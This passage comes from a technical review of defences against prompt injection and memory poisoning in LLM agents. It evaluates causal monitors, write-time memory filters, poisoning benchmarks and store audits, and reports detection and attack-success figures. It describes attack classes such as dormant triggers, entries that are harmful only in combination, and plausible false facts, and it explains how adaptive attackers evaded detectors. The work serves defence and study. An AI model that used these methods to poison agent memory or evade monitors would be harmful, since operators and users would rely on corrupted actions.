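This is the probability of harm after removing the injection from this run and leaving everything else unchanged. It differs from the rate of harm in other runs without an injection, since those may have involved different tasks. If the harmful action would no longer happen, the injection was necessary for it. CausalTrace also follows the graph in both directions to recover the whole chain between the injection and the harm, which an operator could use to see what to undo.

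In principle, this could separate Leong's harmless emails from the attacks, because the result depends on what each email was based on, not just what came before it. But errors in the graph can make the result wrong. For example, if the graph lacks the arrow from a poisoned memory to an email, removing the injection will appear not to affect that email.

Mothukuri and Parizi tested CausalTrace on crowdsourced traces, agent benchmarks, and real and semi-real scenarios. They also released CausalBench, a set of semi-real runs with labelled causal connections, made by injecting attacks into tasks involving services such as GitHub, Slack and Gmail. The abstract of *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes detection as "strong" and better than content-based methods. It also reports high recall of the causal connections but gives no error rates. Without a false positive rate,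 we cannot judge whether CausalTrace avoids the problem that made Leong's detector fail.

A demanding test of a monitor would include harmless runs that look like attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026) includes such runs, along with successful attacks and attacks the agent resisted, in its 12,536 tool-call trajectories from five domains. Its labels mark the step where an injection entered and the steps it corrupted, so researchers can also check whether a monitor has found the right source.

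### When a legitimate tool supplies the value

Even a correct causal graph may not show whether an action was legitimate. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) tested this with a related family of guardrails. One of them, CausalArmor, looks for actions that the user's request no longer decisively supports (Kim, Wallis et al., *Causal Armor*, Google Research, 2026).

To measure support, the guardrail removes one part of the context at a time and estimates how much less likely the proposed action becomes. In simplified form, the score is

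margin = support from the user's request − support from untrusted content

and a low margin suggests an attack. Ahad and colleagues rebuilt this signal from the published description because no code was available for it. They then constructed 24 pairs of cases. In one pair, the user asks for a transfer to Alice and either supplies the account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The payment is identical and equally authorised in both.

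With both Llama and Gemma as scorers, the margin fell in all 24 pairs when the value came from the tool. Transfers to someone the user had not named scored as more suspicious overall, so the signal contains information about attacks. But on average, the score changed more when a legitimate value came from a tool than when an unauthorised action replaced an authorised one. At thresholds that flagged no authorised action, the signal caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

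Complete guardrails had trouble with the same cases. AgentWatcher has a model reason about the influential text using explicit rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged only 4 of 24 authorised actions but 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on reduced attack success from 16% to zero but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%.

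AttriGuard repeats an agent's step with the influence of outside content weakened. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call passes automatically. Otherwise, it may go to a further review. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The review blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it covered and 66% of the authorised ones, but 57.5% of all unauthorised calls had already passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones.

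These results come from small, deliberately difficult sets, and AttriGuard did much better when the agent could continue after a block. In live runs of 14 tasks with contradictory outside text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. After 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, the agent then did what the user wanted. But all nine runs in which AttriGuard blocked an authorised action failed to produce the result the user wanted.

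Ahad and colleagues did not test CausalTrace. CausalTrace's description of an attack includes a path the user never requested, so it too depends on knowing what the user allowed. *APEX* (2026) concludes from the audit that authorisation has to be stated and cannot be inferred from the execution. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) takes a similar approach. It compares a graph of where each argument of a tool call came from with a graph of what the user authorised. It aims to avoid the excessive blocking that occurs when a system treats everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted.

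Long-term memory complicates this comparison because a user may have granted permission in an earlier session, for example by asking the agent to copy an accountant on every invoice. The current request does not contain that permission, so the monitor needs a record of who originally supplied the stored instruction.

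## Checking entries before they are written to memory

A system can later identify who supplied a stored instruction only if it records the source when it stores the entry. Storage is also the last chance to keep a malicious entry out of memory altogether. A write-time check inspects each proposed entry and decides whether to store it. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically have no such check and save whatever the model chooses to save.

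### Four routes into memory

The four routes that Dash and colleagues count differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

When an agent follows an explicit instruction to store something, a monitor can inspect the instruction and the channel it came through. A request to remember something is normal from a user but suspicious in a web page. The channel isn't always conclusive, however, because in one class of attack the injected command takes effect only after the user sends an ordinary reply, so the write appears to follow from something the user said.

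Under a standing policy, the system prompt tells the agent to save relevant or important information, and the model judges what qualifies. There may be no command for a monitor to detect, so it has to compare the proposed entry with the policy. A vague policy provides few criteria for that comparison. As the simplest first defence, Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may store.

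The third route is the summary made when the context window fills up. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this summary is harder to guard than a memory manager that chooses what to store, because a summariser must process the whole window. A monitor can still read the finished summary, which sometimes contains a warning. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), researchers injected a payment account into live Claude Code sessions. The automatic summary kept the account in 19 of 20 sessions, but recorded it as an instruction the agent had declined. The warning disappeared when the attacker supplied data instead of an instruction. The policy that sets what the agent may do for the user's next request then named the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases, compared with 9 of 79 when the attacker injected instructions.

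Agents can also turn a finished task into a reusable skill, a stored procedure for similar tasks. A monitor can inspect the procedure, the run it came from and the results of tests. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that checks each new skill before registering it. The agent runs generated tests if they exist and otherwise tries the skill in an isolated environment. These checks mainly show that a skill works, so they can miss a malicious step that runs without errors. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a skill's current name or author does not establish that its behaviour is legitimate, because an agent may have derived it from a planted skill. The survey recommends recording each version's lineage back to the original source.

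### What two agents stored

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure how often attacks get through these routes. Llama 3.1 70B generated its 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless cases from templates. In each attack case, the agent reads malicious content during an ordinary task, and an LLM judge then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or an equivalent. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running gpt-oss-120b with their default memory settings.

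| Attack class | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Command that waits for a reply from the user | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| False fact that fits the storage policy | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Malicious step in a generated skill | not applicable | 58.3% |
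| Average | 34.3% | 66.7% |

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely Hermes stores information. Hermes saves more under its standing policy, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives repeated claims more chances to survive. The gap is widest for false facts that fit the policy, as we would expect if this explanation were correct. But the two agents differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the policy within one agent, so the explanation is likely but not established.

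Stored entries also influenced later sessions more often on Hermes (64.7% of the time) than on OpenClaw (17.4%). Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Multiplying the write rate by the rate of later influence for each attack class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The agents therefore differ much more in overall success rate than in write rate.

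The setting was partly artificial because, for email, Slack and web tasks, the malicious text arrived in a block labelled as untrusted external data instead of through a real tool call. Another model might store much less.

### Detectors that read the incoming text

The same study ran four prompt injection defences on the text the agents would read. PIGuard and CommandSans use small trained models, and DataFilter uses an 8-billion-parameter model. PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model, here Llama 3.1 70B, to look for injections. In the table, "explicit" attacks are the first three classes above, which leave recognisable markers in the text, and "plausible" attacks are those that resemble ordinary facts or records.

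| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Recall, explicit | Recall, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
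| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |

PromptArmor was clearly the best of the four detectors, while DataFilter flagged harmless cases more than twice as often as attacks. If one document in a thousand carried an attack, only about 6% of PromptArmor's alerts would be for real attacks. Its false positive rate of 1% is also imprecise, because it probably represents just three false alarms. Nearly all the overall rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the detectors ran on about 300 attacks and 300 harmless cases.

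Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining on memory attacks brought no meaningful improvement. That is fair for PromptArmor, which got worse, but it understates the gains for CommandSans, whose false positive rate fell from 45.0% to 8.7% while its recall rose. PIGuard more than doubled its recall on plausible attacks, but it raised more false alarms and its recall on explicit attacks fell slightly. The conclusion is better supported by the three detectors' similar recall on plausible attacks after retraining, which was between 42% and 47% despite their very different designs. Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that the limit is structural, although one synthetic dataset can't rule out that better training data would help.

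In a separate experiment, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found an even larger difference. For *When Agents Remember Too Much*, they wrote each of 16 attacks on office assistants in two styles, one giving firm directions and the other describing false facts or making polite requests. PromptArmor, this time using GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the directive versions and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter detected none in either style.

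Wording also affects what newer models save. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, gave six current models 108 documents with planted content, phrased either bluntly or plainly. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saved something from 12% of the blunt documents and 53% of the plain ones, while Llama 4 Maverick saved something from every document. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved from only 5 of 50 plain documents and GPT-6 Luna from 37. Adding a keyword filter at the point of writing to memory did not change the results for any model. Because the documents came from fixed templates, these rates show how the models compare on simple attacks and may be too low for more careful ones.

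High detection rates on memory attacks are hard to interpret without knowing how the test cases were worded. In *MEMSAD* (2026), GPT-4o-mini caught every poisoned entry at write time, but the entries contained command-style language that was easy to recognise.

### Why a plausible statement passes

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested an attack that used false statements instead of commands. It added three statements for each of 120 questions to the stored chat histories of a memory benchmark. The write-time screen rejected none of the 360 statements. They made up about 1.2% of the stored text, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

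That screen belongs to Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's company, so the result runs against the author's commercial interest. It checks the format of each entry, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for injected commands, and finally uses a language model to check the entry. The full screen caught 83.2% of a standard set of indirect injections. The paper's abstract gives this figure alongside a false positive rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but that rate is for the version without the language model, and the full screen's rate was 3.5%. Without the language model, the injection rules detected none of the injections in the set. Every detection came from the secrets detector, which reacted to strings that looked like credentials.

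Karunanidhi argues that a better text classifier would not solve the problem. If a user has 20 playlists and a stored sentence gives the number as 15, nothing in the sentence reveals the error. A filter would need access to the right answer, and then the agent would hardly need the memory. The argument is convincing for isolated facts but applies less well to claims that a system can check elsewhere, such as a meeting time that also appears in a calendar, although such a check uses more than the incoming text.

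A statement can be true without the agent being allowed to act on it. For example, a supplier's email may give its new bank account correctly, but the operator may still not want an email to change where payments go. The filter would need to know the operator's rules and the source of the statement, and it can't get either from the wording. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a cryptographic signature on the entry proves only that an authorised component wrote it, and that component may itself be compromised. A write-time check also can't account for future events, so it may pass entries that do harm only in combination or on a later trigger. *MemPoison* (2026) was designed to test this problem.

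### A trust score for health records

One response is to combine several weak signals into a score and store only entries that score well. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), using an agent that writes database queries for clinicians and remembers past queries as examples. The attacker's goal was to make the agent confuse one patient with another, so that a later question would return the wrong patient's records.

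The system gave each proposed entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model first assessed whether the generated code was safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer matched the correct one in the dataset. The system then adjusted the score, for example if the entry contained a known pattern for redirecting patient records. It stored only entries with a high enough score and no critical failure.

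With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 proposed entries, which scored between 0 and 0.4. Only two of the entries came from attack queries, so the system apparently rejected harmless ones too. The other attacks may have failed earlier, at the guard's input check. An agent with this defence cannot learn anything, so its perfect record against poisoning has little value.

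With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system considered 151 entries. It accepted 82, all with a score of 1.0, and 54 of those accepted were malicious. It rejected the other 69, which scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

Sunil and colleagues' results point to a problem with the guard's scores rather than its threshold. They describe a calibration problem, in which a strict threshold blocks everything and a lenient one misses subtle attacks, but their two runs used different models, not different thresholds. In the Gemini run, no entry scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have given the same result. Even a threshold of 1.0 would have let in all 54 malicious entries, because the guard gave them the highest possible score.

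A deployed system would also lack the correct answers that the score used, since a hospital would not have them for new questions. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection of patient records against a fixed database of identities, which would address the error more directly than relying on a model's confidence would.

### Three write policies for an office assistant

Torres and colleagues tested stricter ways of deciding what to store. They used five memory systems from the research literature and four models, and delivered their attacks through emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks reached memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

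Their defence, AM-Sentry, offers three write policies. The most lenient asks an LLM judge whether the entry is likely to be useful. The middle policy has the judge score the entry from 0 to 1 on its future usefulness u, its reliability r, how closely it resembles an instruction t, and how trustworthy its origin is o. It then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and admits the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender has t = 1.0 and o = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the policy rejects it. A statement that the judge classes as a fact has t = 0, so its vulnerability is 0 whatever its source. This policy therefore has the same difficulty with false facts as the text filters do.

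The strictest policy gives a judge a seven-item checklist. If the judge flags that an entry could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, the policy rejects it outright. Otherwise, it combines scores for the other six items, which include source, sensitivity and contradictions with other memories. A second judge then checks for signs that an injection compromised the first.

Descriptive attacks were the hardest to detect. The lenient policy admitted about 97% of them with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The middle policy did somewhat better, but still admitted at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini. The strictest policy admitted an average of 15% across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because that model could not handle the detailed checklist. A second screen that inspected memories on retrieval reduced the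 final attack success rate to below 12% for the three larger models and to about 20% for Llama.

The agents stayed nearly as useful in the researchers' own test, a simulated working week with 32 emails and calendar events. When the strict policy or the retrieval screen was active with the memory system A-Mem, the similarity between the agent's answers and reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, and barely changed with DeepSeek. Losses were greater with Llama. ExpeL, a system that remembers past courses of action instead of facts, tended to get worse as the policies became stricter.

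These are the best results of any write-time check described here, but the utility test may be too easy. Torres and colleagues measured the quality of answers and tool calls, which does not show how many legitimate entries the policy rejected. All five sample events in the paper come from inside the company, while the checklist gives untrusted outside senders the lowest score for source. A legitimate change announced by a real supplier would be a harder case. The researchers also chose the weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who did not know about it.

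### When legitimate information comes from outside

Write-time checks seem to add little overhead to everyday conversation and rarely block it. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran several defences on long harmless dialogues and found that an LLM check blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), the same three turns in each of three runs. The check increased token use by 1.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. A filter based on eight injection phrases flagged nothing. Bhowmik did not test attacks, and friendly conversation contains few of the business messages that such a check is likely to mistake for attacks.

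Motwani's workload does include such messages, and some models were so cautious that they lost information even without an added defence. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved three. About one in twenty requests then failed because the necessary detail had not been saved.

The design of the memory system also acts as a filter. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems by planting the same kinds of instruction in each. At least part of the planted content reached memory in about 98% of runs with four of them, but in only 61% with Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session before storing them. Mem0's rate rose to 77% when the researchers tuned the text to each system. Extraction is therefore a modest obstacle, and it can discard useful details along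 with the attack.

A system can store outside information with a label instead of rejecting it, and prevent it from triggering payments or messages until the user confirms it. Motwani tested this with a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. No planted item succeeded on five of the six models, but 4.7% succeeded on the sixth, Llama 4 Maverick. With no attacker present, the agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from 89–100%. Most of that drop came from legitimate outside facts, each of which took one exchange with the user before the system treated it as the user's own.

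## Finding poisoned memory after it has been stored

Some poisoned entries look harmless when the agent writes them. An attacker can split a false conclusion across several plausible entries that mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. An entry can also have no effect until a certain situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report. Evidence against such entries may appear only later, when the agent retrieves them or someone audits the whole store.

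### The MemPoison benchmark

*MemPoison*, by Jifeng Gao and colleagues at Nanjing University, tests defences against entries of this kind. (Another 2026 paper has the same name.) It has 1,227 cases at three levels:

- **Level 1 (353 cases):** a single entry is openly harmful, for example because it replaces a correct address with the attacker's.
- **Level 2 (253 cases):** several entries are harmless separately and harmful together.
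- **Level 3 (621 cases):** a single entry takes effect only under a later condition.

Each case has a harmless history, the attacker's entries and a later task. The attacker's entries arrive through the user, a tool or another agent. The application stores them as whole passages, separate facts, or notes with summaries, and retrieves the three most relevant records for the task. A program then checks whether the answer matches the correct one or the one the attacker wanted.

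Ten models with no defence gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5, so the newer model was no safer. The models answered correctly 94.4% of the time when there was no attack.

These rates don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in practice, because Gao and colleagues selected the cases carefully. Human reviewers examined 2,575 candidates. Most of those they rejected were level 1 cases, often because the attack was too obvious. Most of those they sent back for repair were level 2 cases whose parts failed to combine. The automatic scoring probably also overstates corruption. When checked against human judgments, it labelled as corrupted all 193 answers that two reviewers agreed were corrupted, but also 63 that they considered ambiguous. Comparisons between defences are more reliable because every defence was tested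 on the same cases and scored the same way.

### What the defences stopped

The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer under some of the defences tested.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Source-weighted retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Novelty filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
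| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| LLM judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| First three defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Only source-weighted retrieval acts on memory after it has been stored. It multiplies each entry's relevance to the task by a trust weight: 1.0 for the original history, 0.9 for summaries, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. A tool result with a relevance of 0.8 scores 0.32, so it ranks below a user's statement with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 0.35. The weighting helped greatly at level 2, where an attack can fail if one of its parts drops out of the top three, but hardly at all at the other levels. Summaries also get a higher weight than user input, even if they include text from a tool.

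The novelty filter rejects entries whose vocabulary and addresses differ too much from what the trusted memory already contains. The consistency check looks for entries that appear to overwrite a trusted one. It calculates

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × conflicting address + 0.20 × language announcing a change

and rejects the entry above 0.58. An honest user who announces a new email address already scores 0.55 from the last two terms, so a modest overlap with the old entry is enough for rejection.

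The combined defence removed 91% of the corruption at level 1, 77% at level 2 and 82% at level 3. These results are more encouraging than Gao and colleagues suggest when they stress that write-time checks have a structural blind spot at the two higher levels. The LLM judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, which saw only the proposed entry, its source and a summary of existing memory, yet it reduced corruption at level 3 from 76.7% to 19.2%. A standing order to copy future reports to an outside address, for example, can look suspicious when it arrives, even though it does nothing until a report is due.

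However, Gao and colleagues fixed the cases in advance and did not adapt any attack to these defences, alone or combined, so the low corruption rates apply only to attackers who ignore the defences.

The small loss of accuracy also doesn't measure how often the consistency and novelty filters reject legitimate updates, because the filters admit the harmless history without checking it and the attack-free runs contain no later updates. In a separate test, the researchers moved the fact needed for each task out of the history and into a legitimate update. A control that rejected every update allowed only 3.7% corruption but answered just 2.2% of these tasks correctly. They give no corresponding figure for the combined defence. They aimed to set adjustable thresholds so that a defence kept 85% of clean memories in a calibration set, which would mean losing about one in seven.

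### Removing an entry to see what changes

To find out whether the planted entries caused the corrupted answers, Gao and colleagues removed them from the retrieved set and ran the task again. Let P(r) measure how closely an answer r matches the attacker's, from 0 to 1. If r is the answer with all the retrieved entries and r₋ᵢ the answer without entry i, the influence of that entry is

Δᵢ = P(r) − P(r₋ᵢ)

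For a level 2 attack, they also removed two entries together and compared the joint effect Δᵢⱼ with the separate ones:

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose an attack needs both entries, and P is 0.8 with both present and 0.3 otherwise. Removing either entry alone lowers P by 0.5, and so does removing both, which gives Ω = 0.5. If the two entries contributed independently, Ω would be zero. For level 3, the researchers took the difference between Δ in an ordinary situation and Δ in the situation that activates the entry.

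The average effect of removal was 0.27 at level 1, 0.48 for joint removal at level 2, and 0.41 at level 3 in the activating situation. The level 3 effect was 0.24 smaller in ordinary situations, which confirms that these entries were partly dormant. At level 2, Ω averaged 0.18, so the two separate effects add up to about 0.65, an average of 0.33 each. Removing one part therefore achieved about two thirds of the effect of removing both. Removal corrected between 88.9% and 95.7% of the corrupted answers, depending on the level.

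This is good evidence of cause, but the method diagnoses known attacks and can't yet serve as a detector. It requires knowing which entries the attacker planted and what answer the attacker wanted, and that information isn't available during live monitoring. A monitor could still test whether removing an entry changes the answer, but removing a useful memory can change it too. For example, an assistant's dinner suggestions will change if it loses the entry "The user is vegetarian". The analysis also took about 11 days on a server with four graphics processors, compared with about three days for the main evaluation of all the defences.

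### Comparing the conclusions that memories lead to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks retrieved memories against one another. The agent retrieves four entries for each query, and the model writes out how it would reason from each entry separately to an action. The system reduces this reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, scores how far each chain departs from the others, and excludes any entry whose score exceeds a threshold.

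The system saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a second store. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if one is similar. This is meant to stop an error from becoming a precedent for later errors.

The abstract of *A-MemGuard*, accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the system cuts attack success by over 95%, but that figure matches only the retrieval stage of one experiment. The experiment tested an agent that handles health records against AgentPoison, an attack whose planted entries are retrieved when a query contains a chosen trigger. The share of queries that retrieved a planted entry fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of queries in which the attack achieved its goal fell less, from 100% to between 6.4% and 36.2%, depending on the model and search method. These percentages are multiples of 1/47,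 so the test probably had only 47 queries. On a question-answering task, the improvement was smaller, and in the weakest case attack success fell only from 48.1% to 42.9%.

The success rate of an attack that enters memory through ordinary-looking queries fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on harmless health-record tasks also fell, from 83.0% to 71.3% with one search method and from 76.6% to 75.1% with another.

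A-MemGuard's comparison relies on most of the retrieved entries being unpoisoned. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method fails once planted entries form the consensus. The comparison also needs more than one record, so *MemForm* (2026), which adapted the method to a different memory system, skips the check when only one is available.

Retrieving more entries strengthens the vote. In one of Wei and colleagues' configurations, attack success fell from 42.1% with two entries to 4.3% with eight. But in MemPoison, retrieving more entries increased corruption, most sharply at level 2, because the parts of an attack were more likely to be retrieved together. An operator therefore can't assume that retrieving more entries is safer. A-MemGuard may also be poorly suited to level 2 attacks because it reasons from one memory at a time, and the harmful conclusion may not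 follow from any single memory, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

*MemLineage* points out that even a complete comparison of content can miss poisoned content after an agent has summarised it. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das instead look for signs of coordination in the metadata of retrieved entries, reasoning that an attacker who plants many entries leaves a pattern there.

### Comparing entries with users' questions

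A planted entry has to resemble the victim's future questions, or the agent won't retrieve it. *MEMSAD*, by Ishrith Gowda of the University of California, Berkeley, treats this resemblance as a warning sign. It runs at write time, but its evidence comes from what users have recently asked. In its simplest form, the score of an entry e is its highest similarity to any recent query q:

s(e) = max cos(e, q)

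The version Gowda tested averages this with the mean similarity to all recent queries. It rejects an entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean score of a set of harmless entries.

Retrieval uses the same similarity, and the paper's main theorem is based on this. Under the theorem, small, continuous changes to an entry's vector that lower the simple score also make the entry harder to retrieve for the query it most resembles. But an attacker changes words, which moves the vector in jumps. When Gowda tested attackers who knew the detector's settings, they evaded it in 80% to 100% of cases without making their entries less likely to be retrieved.

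Detection was also weak before the attackers adapted. In a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, the detector caught none of the AgentPoison entries, 40% of those from MINJA (the query-based attack Wei and colleagues also tested) and 20% of those from a third attack. It produced no false positives. It caught every AgentPoison entry when Gowda calibrated it with queries containing the attacker's trigger, but a defender would rarely know the trigger. The test sets had only 5 to 15 planted entries per attack.

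The false positive rate depends heavily on the calibration queries. In another of Gowda's experiments, the detector flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries when the queries matched the agent's normal subjects, 37% when half of the queries matched, and more than 95% when the queries were random. A memory that closely matches what users ask about is often just useful, so this signal will always need careful calibration.

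Gowda also reports that a combination of defences caught every planted entry with no false positives. One of these defences, a watermark that the application adds to legitimate entries, achieved the same result alone in simulation. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails when an agent's automatic storage bypasses the application's control over what enters memory.

### Auditing the whole store

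An audit can run between sessions, so users don't have to wait for it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a system that periodically examines every memory entry and gradually reduces the influence of suspicious ones. DREAM assumes that only a small fraction of entries are malicious.

DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and measures how the vector responds. It sums three numbers, flags entries whose total is unusually low for the store, and raises their suspicion score s. Each entry has a weight w, which multiplies its relevance at retrieval. For entries that DREAM does not reinforce, the weight shrinks at every audit:

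new w = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − u)

Here u measures how useful the entry has been in past tasks, and λ₀ and k are settings. With λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, an entry with s = 0.5 and u = 0 keeps 9% of its weight after one audit. DREAM reinforces an entry only if it looks stable and has been useful enough. By the same formula, an entry with no suspicion and no record of use keeps 67% after one audit and about 14% after five, so harmless but rarely needed memories may fade too.

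Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with A-MemGuard on two newer models. The table shows how often AgentPoison attacks succeeded on two sets of health records (eICU and MIMIC-III) and a question-answering task (StrategyQA).

| Task and model | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| MIMIC-III, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 12.1% | 0% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
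| eICU, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| MIMIC-III, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 3.6% | 0% |
| StrategyQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 62.0% | 3.5% |

A-MemGuard helped in every one of these tests, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The tests come from a team with a competing method. A-MemGuard also took 2.1 times as long as DREAM to answer ten queries and used about 74,700 tokens, compared with DREAM's 46,500, because it repeats its comparison for every query.

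DREAM's results are excellent, but its explanation for them is doubtful. One of its three numbers is the similarity between an entry's original and noisy vectors, and another, which the paper calls semantic coherence, is the same similarity on a different scale. Because the noise has no preferred direction, that similarity depends only on the vector's length and on chance, regardless of the entry's content. Any real signal must come from the lengths of the vectors or from the remaining number, which also measures how close an entry is to the average of the store.

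The paper's own experiments add to the doubt. On eICU with GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded 3.7% of the time when DREAM used only the similarity and 2.1% when it used only the remaining number, but 77.0% when it used both without the coherence term. Two signals that each work well alone should not fail like this when added together. DREAM is also sensitive to its settings. On the question-answering task, one change to k reduced accuracy to 32.4%, and the headline figure of 61.2% is the best result from the same search over settings. DREAM would need independent tests on other stores before anyone relied on it.

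### Removing bad entries once found

A-MemGuard excludes a suspicious entry from the current query but leaves it in the store, where later queries can retrieve it again. DREAM also keeps such entries but gives them less weight, so a mistaken judgment is easier to reverse than if the entry had been deleted.

Deletion works well if the operator knows exactly what to delete. In a further MemPoison test, Gao and colleagues deleted the planted entries and let the application retrieve replacements, after which between 90.5% and 96.4% of the previously corrupted answers became correct. They could identify the records derived from each attack because they had planted the attacks themselves. An operator who deletes only the original entry may leave its content in a summary or a skill.

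*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a recovery test on a store with 30 planted entries. It scores each procedure as

recovery = harmonic mean(E, U) × R

where E is the share of poison removed, U the share of useful memory kept, and R the resistance to the poison coming back. A procedure that does nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero.

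Provenance records and rollback to an earlier state worked best. This result favours the paper's own format, which records provenance for every entry, but it is also consistent with the failures of content-based checks. The content detectors from OWASP Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool, scored only 0.036 because they look for injection phrases and leaked secrets, and these entries contained plausible false facts. In Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool's maintainer describes its current rule-based detectors as "a first layer".

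A malicious instruction can be embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source. Deleting that entry would also delete the fact it records, so no automatic procedure could remove the instruction and still preserve useful memory. The memorywire recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to review.

Provenance can also help with material derived from a deleted record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each part of a stored skill to the records of the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the dependent skills from search until they are repaired.

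## Linking evidence across separate sessions

An audit may find a poisoned memory, but the evidence of how it got there is usually in an earlier session. Most of the detectors described so far, including CUSUM and most LLM judges, carry nothing over from one session to the next. In the earlier example of the false rule about reports, the first session contains a document and a saved memory, and the second contains the recall of that memory and an email. A detector that resets between sessions has to evaluate each one separately, and either could be ordinary work.

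Attackers already exploit this gap. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

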